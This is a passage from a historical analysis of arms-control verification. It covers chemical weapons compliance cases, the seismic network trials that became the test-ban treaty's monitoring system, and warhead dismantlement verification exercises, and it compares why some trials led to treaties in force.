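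The poisoning supports the charge that the declarations left out something important, which inspections of declared stores were unlikely to find. It does not prove that Russia had hidden a large stock of Novichok in 1994, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount, which a laboratory could have made recently. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, so using Novichok this way was illegal even before the agents were added to the schedules in 2020. Until then, however, Russia could have insisted during a challenge inspection that inspectors test only for scheduled chemicals.

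In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. This was their first change to the lists, and it took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that his blood and urine contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not itself listed.

Syria's case was similar on a larger scale. It joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals for destruction, yet international investigators found that its government used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

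Governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, the Convention's main remedy for undeclared weapons. No government had requested one by January 2003, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison rather than request a challenge inspection.

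## Seismic network trials before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1976 to the present

In January 1994, the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists had been preparing for such a ban since 1976. By 1994 they had held two worldwide trials of a monitoring network and were planning a third.

### A permanent group of experts

Explosions in the atmosphere or under water are fairly easy to detect, because they send out sound and radio waves or scatter radioactive debris. A deeply buried explosion may be detectable at a distance only through seismic waves. Experts from East and West agreed on this in Geneva in 1958, according to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), written by an Italian seismologist who later helped to plan the trials. The experts discussed a network of about 170 control posts, each with about ten seismometers, which would have identified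 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the American side about 100. Nobody built the network, and the dispute over inspections helped to prevent a complete ban in 1963.

Scientists occasionally returned to Geneva to present papers. After one such meeting in July 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva conference created the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, usually called the Group of Scientific Experts.

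The Group's mandate was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, the centres for processing it and the cost of those centres. It could not negotiate a treaty or rule on whether a tremor was a nuclear test, which each government would decide for itself. Governments appointed the members, who wrote their main reports by consensus. States outside the conference could take part by invitation, as Norway did. Norway also supplied the Group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, for all twenty years of its existence.

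The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held separate talks on a test ban in the late 1970s, but the talks ended without a treaty. The Reagan administration then opposed any further limits on testing. The Group continued because its mandate, which the conference had renewed in August 1979, did not depend on any negotiation. It ran small data exchanges in 1980 and 1981 and held workshops, with each country paying its own costs.

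The Group's work was also useful to governments that did not want a ban. They could still want better seismology, and taking part in a committee of scientists in Geneva did not commit them to anything. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe how the Pentagon's research agency had paid since 1968 for seismic stations in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. By 1970 the agency's programme for detecting underground explosions had cost about $450 million. In 1991 one of its officials wrote that the Norwegian research had improved operational surveillance systems around the world. According to a CTBTO account, the Group kept the idea of a ban alive during these years, though it progressed "in fits and starts".

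### Measurements and waveforms

The Group's first report, in March 1978, proposed linking more than 50 observatories to international data centres. It divided their data into two levels:

- Level I data are short measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. Every station would send them routinely.
- Level II data are mainly the recorded waveforms themselves. A station would send them only on request, for events of particular interest.

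With Level I data alone, other countries have to trust a station's reading of its own records. An analyst might misread a signal, and a government with something to hide could leave one out. Waveforms let others repeat the measurement, but they take up far more space. In the 1991 trial, national centres sent about 500 megabytes of data, which would have taken about 20 months over a telegraph line carrying 75 bits a second. The Group started with Level I because waveforms were so large and because the Soviet Union and its allies preferred to move in small steps.

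| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and waveforms on request from auxiliary ones |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington and Canberra | Arlington, Virginia, near Washington |

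### The first test: weather telegraphs, 1984

National weather services exchange their observations through a telecommunications network run by the World Meteorological Organization, which opened it to regular seismic messages in December 1983. The Group tested the network the following autumn. Stations sent their Level I readings to the three data centres. Each centre worked out where and when the events had happened and sent bulletins back to the participants.

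Most stations still recorded on analogue equipment, and an analyst had to measure the signals. The Group's own account, the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), puts this work at two to eight hours a day per station. A large event could require more than 50 measurements. Small local events were a particular burden. The Scott Base station in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the trial, and other stations reported hundreds of quarry blasts. Some analysts left out weak local events because they thought them useless, and some could not always tell a local earthquake from an industrial explosion. A small nuclear test might be hard to pick out among these events.

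Only 74 per cent of data messages reached the centres at first, and 83 per cent after the centres had asked for the missing ones to be resent. The rate was 96 per cent for messages from Europe and 40 per cent for those from Peru. The Group thought poor organisation was probably the main cause of the losses. Some countries had joined too late for the weather network to arrange routes for their messages, and others used the wrong headers. Operators at some relay stations still split long messages into pages out of habit, which caused problems for modern receiving equipment.

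Each centre asked for missing messages independently, so stations often sent the same message several times. The network also generated copies by itself, which increased total traffic by about 30 per cent. Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986), in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, report that the Washington centre had to keep rewriting its software because participants departed from the agreed format in new ways. Early in November the centre replaced its 75-baud line with one sixteen times as fast, which they call crucial to the test's success.

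Because of the losses, the three centres were also working from different data. If each received 83 per cent of the messages and lost the others at random, only 57 per cent would have reached all three. The true figure was probably higher, because a fault at the sending end would affect every centre equally. The Group recommended giving priority to matching the centres' databases. It also wanted at least six weeks of preparation instead of two, and modern digital recording at every station.

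The test could not show how small an explosion the network would detect, because the Group was testing only its procedures and used stations wherever participants already had them.

### The second test: four centres, 1991

In July 1986, two weeks after American scientists had begun installing seismometers near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva told the conference that exchanging waveforms could make the system much more effective. After years of staying away, Soviet experts began to attend technical workshops outside Geneva. Viktor Mikhailov, who later led the Soviet technical team in the Joint Verification Experiment, visited Norway's seismic centre in May 1987, and a Norwegian diplomat heard him tell his colleagues that its new station was "amazing".

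That station, NORESS, was an array, a group of seismometers whose recordings a computer adds together. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so the computer shifts the recordings to line them up before adding them. Adding *N* recordings makes the signal *N* times as large, but background noise that is unrelated between instruments grows only by √*N*. In the ideal case, 25 instruments therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. The delays also show which direction the wave came from. On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union exploded a device of about 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 kilometres from Norway. Ringdal and his co-authors know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that automatically detected and reported it, both of them Norwegian arrays.

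The second test used 12 arrays and 48 single stations, and collected data for 42 consecutive days. National centres reported about 65,000 signals and sent more than 80,000 waveform segments. Some transmission faults were less serious than in 1984. Fewer than 2 per cent of messages contained format errors, and the Group thought the communications had generally worked very well. But about 20 per cent of the signal reports missed their deadline, and the data centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. Final bulletins, due after seven days, were usually a day or two late and occasionally more than two weeks late.

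The more serious faults were in the analysis. According to the Group's preliminary findings, in a report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event. They also disagreed about which events had occurred. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, another 20 per cent by three, and the remaining 40 per cent by two or fewer. A government checking on a suspicious tremor could have found it in one centre's list and not in another's.

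The political argument for several centres was that, with one in Moscow and one in Washington, neither superpower had to depend on the other's analysis. But the four centres each did the same work and then had to reconcile their results every day. Ringdal and his co-authors say the test confirmed that the final system should have only one centre.

The Group had also not yet addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It reported that this was crucially important for governments and that the 1991 data gave them a common basis for studying it. A case made public in June 1992 shows why detection was not enough. A Russian newspaper revealed that Soviet scientists had set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine in September 1979, apparently to clear it of methane. Norwegian seismologists searched their archive and found that their large array, 2,200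 kilometres away, had detected the explosion automatically, but the computer had placed it nearly 500 kilometres from the mine. An analyst had judged the signal too poor to include in the final bulletin, and the station had since discarded the waveforms.

### The third test: one centre, 1995 to 2000

For the third test, the Group changed both what stations sent and where they sent it. Primary stations transmitted their waveforms continuously to a single centre in Arlington, which could measure the signals itself. Auxiliary stations supplied waveforms on request to help the centre locate events more accurately. The distinction between Level I and Level II, which had shaped the Group's work since 1978, no longer mattered much.

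The centre also needed a better way to match signals to events. The usual method began with a guess at the location and then searched for signals that fitted it. Ringdal and Tormod Kværna had developed an alternative in 1989, called generalized beamforming, which works roughly as follows:

1. The computer covers the earth with a grid of points, 2,562 in one version.
2. For each point, it calculates how long a wave would take to reach each station.
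3. It subtracts those travel times from the arrival times that the stations recorded.
4. If enough stations then point to the same starting time, it declares an event at that place.

An American contractor extended the method to the whole world for the Arlington centre, though analysts still had to review the results. After a year and a half of operation, the Group concluded in its *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) that a single centre could collect and analyse the expected volume of data on time. It wanted further work on estimating the depth and magnitude of events, and on protecting the data from tampering. It also recommended that independent experts regularly review the centre, which was sensible because there was no longer a second centre to compare it with.

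The centre employed about 50 people full time and cost an estimated $30 million a year, most of which the United States paid. That is slightly more than the United States spent on its whole share of the Joint Verification Experiment. The Group acknowledged that the communication links, which each country arranged separately with the centre, could have been cheaper and more efficient.

A comparison with other earthquake catalogues over the first 18 months put the detection threshold at about magnitude 3.5, with 90 per cent confidence. This threshold cannot have applied everywhere, since the Group called the network's performance very uneven. Too many stations were in Europe, North America and Australia. Still, the 0.2-kiloton Soviet test of 1988 had registered magnitude 4.1 at NORESS, so a network with a threshold of 3.5 would detect even smaller explosions in hard rock like Kazakhstan's.

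A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic waves that enter the surrounding rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. Theory predicts that it weakens high-frequency waves less than low-frequency ones, and small decoupled explosions in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed this. But high-frequency waves fade over long distances, so a network needs stations fairly close to the site to detect them.

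The Norwegian researchers also developed a way to draw conclusions when the network detected nothing. An ordinary detection threshold is the smallest event that a network should be able to detect. Their method, threshold monitoring, uses the actual noise at each moment to calculate the largest event that could have happened at a given place without being detected. They estimate that it could improve monitoring of the Soviet Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya by about one magnitude unit. The detectors in the Black Sea experiment could not set a similar upper limit, because shielding could hide a warhead of any size. Even with threshold monitoring, a limit on magnitude does not establish a limit on yield, because an explosion in a cavity produces a weaker signal.

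### How the trial became the treaty's network

The treaty negotiators relied on the Group from the start. Under their mandate, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organization, they were to take the Group's work into account. In March 1994 members of the Group presented their plans for the third test. Later that year the negotiators formed a committee of monitoring experts, chaired by the British seismologist Peter Marshall. Many of the Group's members took part. The committee's list of 50 primary stations came largely from the third test. The negotiators asked the Group to propose the auxiliary stations and made only slight changes to its proposal before settling on 120.

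The trial network differed considerably from the treaty's network. By August 1996, 32 of the treaty's 50 primary stations were taking part in the test, but only 38 of its 120 auxiliary stations were. The negotiators had cut stations in well-covered regions and added others in places where communications were difficult and few countries had joined the trial. The treaty's network would therefore cover the world more evenly.

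The negotiators added three technologies to seismic monitoring in what became the International Monitoring System. The system has 60 stations that listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, 11 that listen for explosions in the oceans, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, with 16 laboratories to support them. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but escaping radioactivity is better evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* describes the system as the only global one to use all four technologies.

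Following the Group's original principle, the treaty has international staff collect and analyse the data but leaves each member state to decide whether an event was a violation. This arrangement made a single centre easier to accept, since any government could obtain the data and check the analysis. It also left the hardest part of the task, identifying an explosion, to governments with very different levels of expertise. In 1996 the Group was still recommending that the future centre test and introduce methods for calculating the measurements that characterise a source.

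The third test continued long after the treaty was completed. The organisation preparing for the treaty began building its own system in Vienna in 1997, while the Arlington centre went on producing bulletins. The centre closed in March 2000, and the United States gave the centre's software and documentation to the Vienna organisation. At least one of the centre's analysts, the Norwegian Bernt Hokland, later worked in Vienna. Also in 2000, a Norwegian array became the first certified station in the treaty's network.

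### A working network without a treaty in force

The rule for entry into force has proved a greater obstacle than any technical problem. At first, many delegations expected the treaty to take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. But by 1996 that convention was approaching the 65 ratifications it needed without the United States or Russia, and negotiators did not want a test ban without the main nuclear powers. To avoid arguing over each country by name, they required ratification by the 44 conference members that had nuclear reactors, which gave each of them a veto.

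India blocked the text in Geneva, where the conference worked by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It opened for signature two weeks later. The Group's third test was still running when the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. The trials could have done little to answer senators' worries about cheating, because nobody had tried to hide an explosion during them.

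At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect had not, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations (Johnson 2009). The number of holdouts had fallen to eight by 2021, then returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By July 2026, the treaty had 31 more ratifications than in 2008 but was no closer to taking effect. Three of the nine holdouts, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have not signed it.

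The network has operated throughout. In October 2006, when it was about 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, a low-yield explosion, and the network detected the five later tests as well. North Korea was not trying to hide the tests, so the detections are better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of its ability to catch cheating. The stations also recorded the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and radioactivity from the 2011 Fukushima accident, which gives governments further reasons to pay for them.

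Data exchange that depends on goodwill can still end abruptly. From 1992, a seismic array at Apatity, in north-western Russia, sent its recordings to Norway under an agreement between two research institutes. The transmissions stopped in September 2020, after Russian authorities barred sending waveforms to foreign organisations.

### Why the Group succeeded

People who took part in the Group attribute its success to its long mandates, its freedom to choose its own leaders, and the institutions in many countries that provided staff and money. Ringdal and colleagues also credit the trust that members built over the years and the favourable politics of the 1990s. Console recalls receptions where experts from both sides of the Cold War met informally. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) cited the Group as a prime example of an international expert group.

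The Group worked under the same mandate from 1979 until at least 1991, with many of the same people, but moved slowly before 1986 and much faster afterwards, so continuity cannot explain its pace. It proposed exchanging waveforms in 1978 but did not try this worldwide until 1991. In between, computers and communications improved greatly, and Soviet policy changed. Until it did, trust among the scientists had not been enough to overcome Soviet caution. Continuity did mean that when governments decided they wanted a treaty, they had a tested design and people who knew how to run it.

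The money came from fewer countries than took part. Norway, one of the most active members, could not afford to host a data centre for either of the first two tests. The third depended on the United States, which paid for the Arlington centre and for many of the links from stations abroad, because American agencies wanted to monitor foreign nuclear tests with or without a ban. A group with equally good scientists but no such sponsor would probably have produced only reports and small trials.

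It is also doubtful that the treaty needed twenty years of seismic trials. The negotiators had little shared experience of the other three technologies, yet they agreed on 151 stations for them in about two and a half years. Seismology was different because governments had been arguing since 1958 about whether it could detect underground tests, and opponents of a ban could easily have objected to an untried network. The trials weakened that objection. They also saved money, because the Vienna organisation could take over a working data centre instead of designing one from scratch.

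## Warhead dismantlement trials without a treaty, 1996 to the present

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began studying how to verify that the two countries' surplus weapons plutonium would never be used in weapons again. No treaty covered this. START limited missiles, bombers and the warheads they carried, but a government that took a warhead off a missile could store it or reuse its plutonium. Both countries would have to let outsiders check the surplus, but inspectors in Field Test 34 had learned a good deal about weapon design from such checks.

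### The Trilateral Initiative

According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), Russia proposed the study that became the Trilateral Initiative. Experts from the three parties normally met five times a year until 2002. Russia and the United States had legal as well as military reasons for secrecy, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them, and the IAEA's inspectors come from many countries.

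Existing IAEA arrangements were too weak for the purpose. In 1993 the United States had placed ten tons of highly enriched uranium and two tons of plutonium under the agency's monitoring, but it could take them back at will. Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project. As Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recalls, the experts considered four levels of ambition:

1. accept only material with no secret properties;
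2. accept material in secret forms too, without trying to establish that it came from warheads;
3. confirm that each item is a warhead or a particular part of one;
4. start when warheads come off their missiles and follow them from there.

They chose the second. This made the task manageable, but it left out the question that the inspectors of 1967 had failed to answer, whether a weapon was real. The experts also assumed that losing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could matter strategically, and used that figure to decide how many containers to check. For example, if 100 of 10,000 containers were empty, inspectors choosing at random would have to measure about 295 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container.

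### How an information barrier works

The group first looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets at all, and found none. It settled on ordinary detectors inside a system that would not let their readings out. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design, called AVNG:

1. The operators calibrate the gamma-ray detector, record the background radiation and test the neutron counter on a californium source.
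2. The host puts a closed container into a shielded chamber.
3. The two detectors measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it.
4. Simple computers analyse the readings. They have no hard drives, their programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data stay in memory that empties when the power goes off.
5. A separate unit compares the results with agreed thresholds and sends only "yes" or "no" through a one-way link to a display outside.
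6. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power and the data disappear.

The inspector learns whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade (less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239), and whether there is more of it than an agreed mass.

The third answer requires both detectors. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons, so the neutron counter can estimate its mass, *m*. The gamma-ray lines give *r*, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Ignoring the minor isotopes, the total mass of plutonium *M* is

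*M* = *m*(1 + 1/*r*)

Suppose the detectors find 60 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06. The container then holds 1,060 grams of plutonium. If the threshold is 500 grams, all three answers are "yes", and the inspector never learns the total mass or the ratio. American scientists used a 500-gram threshold in a demonstration in 2000 because the government had already disclosed that every plutonium core in an American weapon contains at least that much. The Trilateral Initiative had still not set its own threshold in 2001.

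The threshold has to be well below the mass an honest host delivers. If the measured mass has a standard error of 5 per cent, a container with 510 grams would fail about one time in three. But a low threshold also makes cheating easier. A host could keep 460 of the 1,060 grams, submit the other 600, and still pass more than 999 times in 1,000.

### Attributes and templates

The three questions concern attributes, which are properties that any weapons plutonium should have. The alternative is a template, a recording of the radiation from an item that both sides accept as genuine. The device keeps the recording behind the barrier and reports whether later items match it. A good template would expose the swap of 600 grams for 1,060, and could also expose many dummy weapons. But somebody has to establish that the first item is genuine, and the recording must be kept secret from the inspector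 and protected from tampering by the host. Shea says the group did not attempt the third level partly because templates are difficult to authenticate.

Physicists have since proposed ways to compare warheads without storing such a recording. The Federation of American Scientists describes two of them. One, from 2014, fires neutrons at an item and in effect measures only how it differs from a reference. The other, from 2016, scrambles the measurement physically, without electronics or software. Both could make matching safer, but neither can prove that the reference weapon is real.

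### Why both sides must trust the same device

The host fears the device will record or transmit its secrets, and the inspector fears it will show a green light whatever is in the container. Giving each side its own device would not help, because the host would not let an unexamined device near a weapon and the inspector would not trust one the host controlled. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, Mayhew explains, the host would test it by undisclosed methods and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had tampered with it. The group concluded that all three parties would have to design, build and test the equipment together.

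The demonstration in 2000 showed a Russian delegation how this trust might develop. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings on display. They then switched to secure mode and measured a real nuclear weapon component, showing the visitors only the answers. Still in secure mode, they remeasured one of the samples, chosen by the Russians, to show that its answers had not changed. The AVNG design also keeps the measuring electronics separate from the security switches, so a dishonest builder could not easily program the electronics to behave differently in secure mode.

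Secrecy made the equipment harder to maintain. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when even the engineers could not see the readings. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, which would let the engineers diagnose the faults but add to the inspector's concerns.

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly settled a model agreement that would bar material from returning to weapons use. But a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn political attention away, and neither George W. Bush's administration nor Vladimir Putin's was as keen on the project as its predecessor. The two governments ended it in September 2002. The project's final report found "no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from verifying the material. Mayhew is less sure, because the parties had not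 settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or when material became irreversibly unusable. The two countries' laboratories kept working on the AVNG, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

### Norway and Britain exchange roles

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so when the two began working together in 2007 they had to avoid using any real weapons data. In their first exercises, held in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009, they swapped roles. Norwegians played hosts from Torland, a nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from Luvania. The "Odin" bomb that Torland was dismantling contained a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the result in a paper for that year's NPT review conference.

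After each stage of dismantlement, the hosts presented a sealed container, and a jointly designed information barrier showed a green light if it detected the declared material. The inspectors used ordinary detectors to confirm that every other container was free of radioactivity before it left. They closed off rooms and containers with seals covered in glitter, whose random pattern would be hard to copy, and compared photographs of each seal taken at different times.

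The light was green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. But they could not confirm that the first object was an Odin bomb, which the two governments call the "initialisation problem". The light showed only that the container held the kind of source the software recognised.

Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, but that confidence is also open to question. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. The paper acknowledges "obvious weaknesses" on both sides and several moments when the hosts might have diverted material. The teams had also become friendlier during the week, which may have added to their confidence.

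The result was different when the two countries met in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British were now the hosts and had instructions to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) records that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the containers were made. They therefore could not judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool a radiation measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that Britain and the United States found something similar in a dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which the two sides' confidence was easy to disrupt.

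In autumn 2012 the British-Norwegian team tested its barrier on real plutonium, in samples of hundreds of grams, at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2015 the barrier could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in laboratory tests, but the two governments still called it a research tool.

### Four countries at a former bomb store

In 2015 Britain and Norway joined the United States and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017 the four held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a British air base with disused nuclear weapon stores. The UK government's *National Report of the United Kingdom on the NPT* calls it the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament. Participants simulated an inspection to check a country's declarations about its weapons. Smartt explains in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* that the planners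 wanted objects that resembled the real ones without revealing anything about weapon design.

The British government reports "a broad range of lessons", particularly on running inspection teams from several countries, but gives no measure of how well the inspectors did. LETTERPRESS therefore provides less evidence about detection than Field Test 34 did fifty years earlier, when the organisers counted every mistake.

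### The failed inspection at Jülich

France and Germany organised two exercises, both called NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The exercises were part of the work of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 countries led by the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation. In September 2019, some 30 experts from 13 countries rehearsed dismantling a warhead, using substitute radioactive material, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. The organisers concluded that countries with and without nuclear weapons could verify disarmament together. Evaluators complained that the seals took too long and wanted more flexible procedures.

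The second exercise, in April 2022, brought together experts from 11 countries. A source of californium and barium imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. According to the organisers' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the teams first checked the dismantlement room for hidden material with a neutron detector and a gamma-ray camera. An American template system, TRIS, then checked that the warhead in its container was the expected one. After the hosts had dismantled the warhead out of sight, the teams were to put an electronic seal on the container of nuclear material before moving it.

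Instead, the hosts suggested sealing it in another room, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had checked that room for hidden material. One of its two cameras failed, the terminal for the seal broke down, and the hosts' technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated. For part of this time only one inspector was watching. The inspectors later said they could not rule out that a host leaning over the open container had removed something, or that their colleague had been distracted or bribed. They refused to confirm that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion.

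The hosts were certain that no material had gone missing, and the documentation records no diversion. The inspectors were still right to refuse, because their task was to rule out diversion. TRIS made a new template of the container afterwards, but this could not close the gap because there was no earlier recording of the material in that form for comparison. A real treaty commission would have faced an honest host, a suspicious record and no way to repeat the step. The pandemic had kept the teams from preparing together, which explains some of the confusion. But the organisers had also loosened the procedures in response to the 2019 evaluation, and the 2022 evaluators asked for stricter ones.

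### Whether the methods are unready or unwanted

Britain and Norway have mostly given technical reasons why these methods are not in use. At their 2011 workshop, delegates from the United States and 12 countries without nuclear weapons widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. The initialisation problem remains, and in the 2009 exercise the players only pretended to authenticate their equipment.

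Shea's account suggests that governments did not want the verification methods. By 2002 the parties had essentially agreed on how to begin verification at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States, but then they stopped. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) estimates that nuclear powers have destroyed 60,000 warheads since 1968, so governments have been willing to dismantle weapons without such checks.

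The technology for confirming that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium was nearly ready twenty years ago, but no government adopted it, which suggests a lack of demand. Confirming that a warhead is real without exposing its design is a technical problem that nobody has yet shown how to solve. Lack of demand still seems the more basic cause, because further progress on that problem would require money and access to real warheads, which only governments can provide. Mayhew describes a trap in which experts don't develop methods because no agreement is in sight, and governments that later want an agreement find no methods ready.

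Governments can also gain from trials whose results they never use. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, examines British verification research as both "substance and performance". In its national report, Britain presents the research as part of its duty to pursue disarmament under the NPT and also defends raising the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Paying for a trial is therefore weak evidence that a government wants a treaty, though the research may still be worthwhile.

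### The work in 2025 and 2026

The four-country partnership held a second exercise, with about 40 participants, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to the Norwegian radiation safety authority (DSA, 2024), the new element was continuous monitoring of a site to ensure that nobody was secretly building or maintaining weapons there. This addresses a weakness of the earlier exercises, in which a host could dismantle one warhead under inspection while making another elsewhere. The partnership then planned to combine its research on inspection strategies and trustworthy equipment into a joint product by 2025.

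Russia was a full partner in the Trilateral Initiative but does not belong to the four-country partnership. New START has expired, and the 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without agreement on an eight-page final document (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). France and Germany, the sponsors of the Jülich exercises, have drawn closer on nuclear deterrence. In July 2026 their leaders discussed plans for German forces to join a French nuclear exercise for the first time, according to the Arms Control Association's *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time*.

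Some researchers are trying to verify dismantlement without examining the secret parts of the warhead. A team at Sandia National Laboratories looks in the leftover non-nuclear parts for radioactive traces that could show the parts came from a real weapon. Sandia's *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* gives the next step as a series of measurements at Y-12, the Tennessee plant where inspectors analysed uranium in 1967.

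## Why some trials were followed by treaties in force and others were not

Governments have rehearsed dismantling warheads for thirty years without agreeing a treaty, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force little more than two years after the 1988 explosions. The table lists features that might explain such differences. It includes two cases from outside the main series: biological weapons, where practice visits came before a draft agreement that failed, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which the two sides held no comparable joint trial.

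| Case | Treaty text at the time | Sponsor | Secrets at risk | Consent needed | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field Test 34, 1967 | None | US government | Warhead design | Two states | No |
| Seismic networks, from 1984 | None until the 1990s | Governments | Few | 44 named states | No |
| Chemical weapons trials, from 1986 | Draft | Governments, with industry | Trade secrets, military sites | Any 65 states | Since 1997 |
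| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Signed in 1974 | Both governments | Test sites, some warhead data | Two states | Since 1990 |
| Black Sea, 1989 | Draft START, with these missiles in dispute | Private American group, Soviet scientists | Warhead design, ships' weapons | Two states | No |
| START trials, 1989 to 1990 | Draft | Both governments | Bombers and missiles | Two states when signed | 1994 to 2009 |
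| Warhead dismantlement, from 1996 | None | Governments | Warhead design | No treaty proposed | No |
| Biological weapons visits, 1990s | Draft from 1997 | Governments | Trade secrets, biodefence | About 55 states, by consensus | No |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No joint trial | No joint trial | Missile production | Two states | 1988 to 2019 |

Nine cases are too few to distinguish statistically between six explanations, but we can still ask which case each explanation fits best and which it fits worst.

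### Political will and technical readiness

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that political will at the top explains which treaties entered into force, since the Senate approved it unanimously once a president wanted it. The comprehensive test ban is the strongest counterexample, because Bill Clinton wanted that treaty and the Senate rejected it. According to Corden, senators questioned whether the ban was verifiable and what harm undetected cheating might do. They also doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and that the treaty served national security, and no seismic trial could have answered those two objections.

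Explaining a treaty by political will is circular if the only evidence that leaders wanted the treaty is that they got it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, comes close to this circularity when it mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Yet Moscow agreed in 1987 to destroy an entire class of missiles. The institute could reply that those missiles were no longer critical, but then the only way to identify a critical capability is to see what a government refuses to give up. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 is better evidence of will because it came before the agreements it might explain.

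The technical readiness explanation fits Field Test 34 best, because the inspectors had no reliable way to tell real weapons from fakes. Coe and Vaynman give another example from outside the trials. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

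The comprehensive test ban is again the worst fit, since its monitoring network works but the treaty is still not in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits poorly for the opposite reason, because the US Senate approved it although American intelligence agencies had little confidence that they could detect small violations. How good a verification method has to be depends partly on how much a government wants the agreement.

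### A treaty text and an official sponsor
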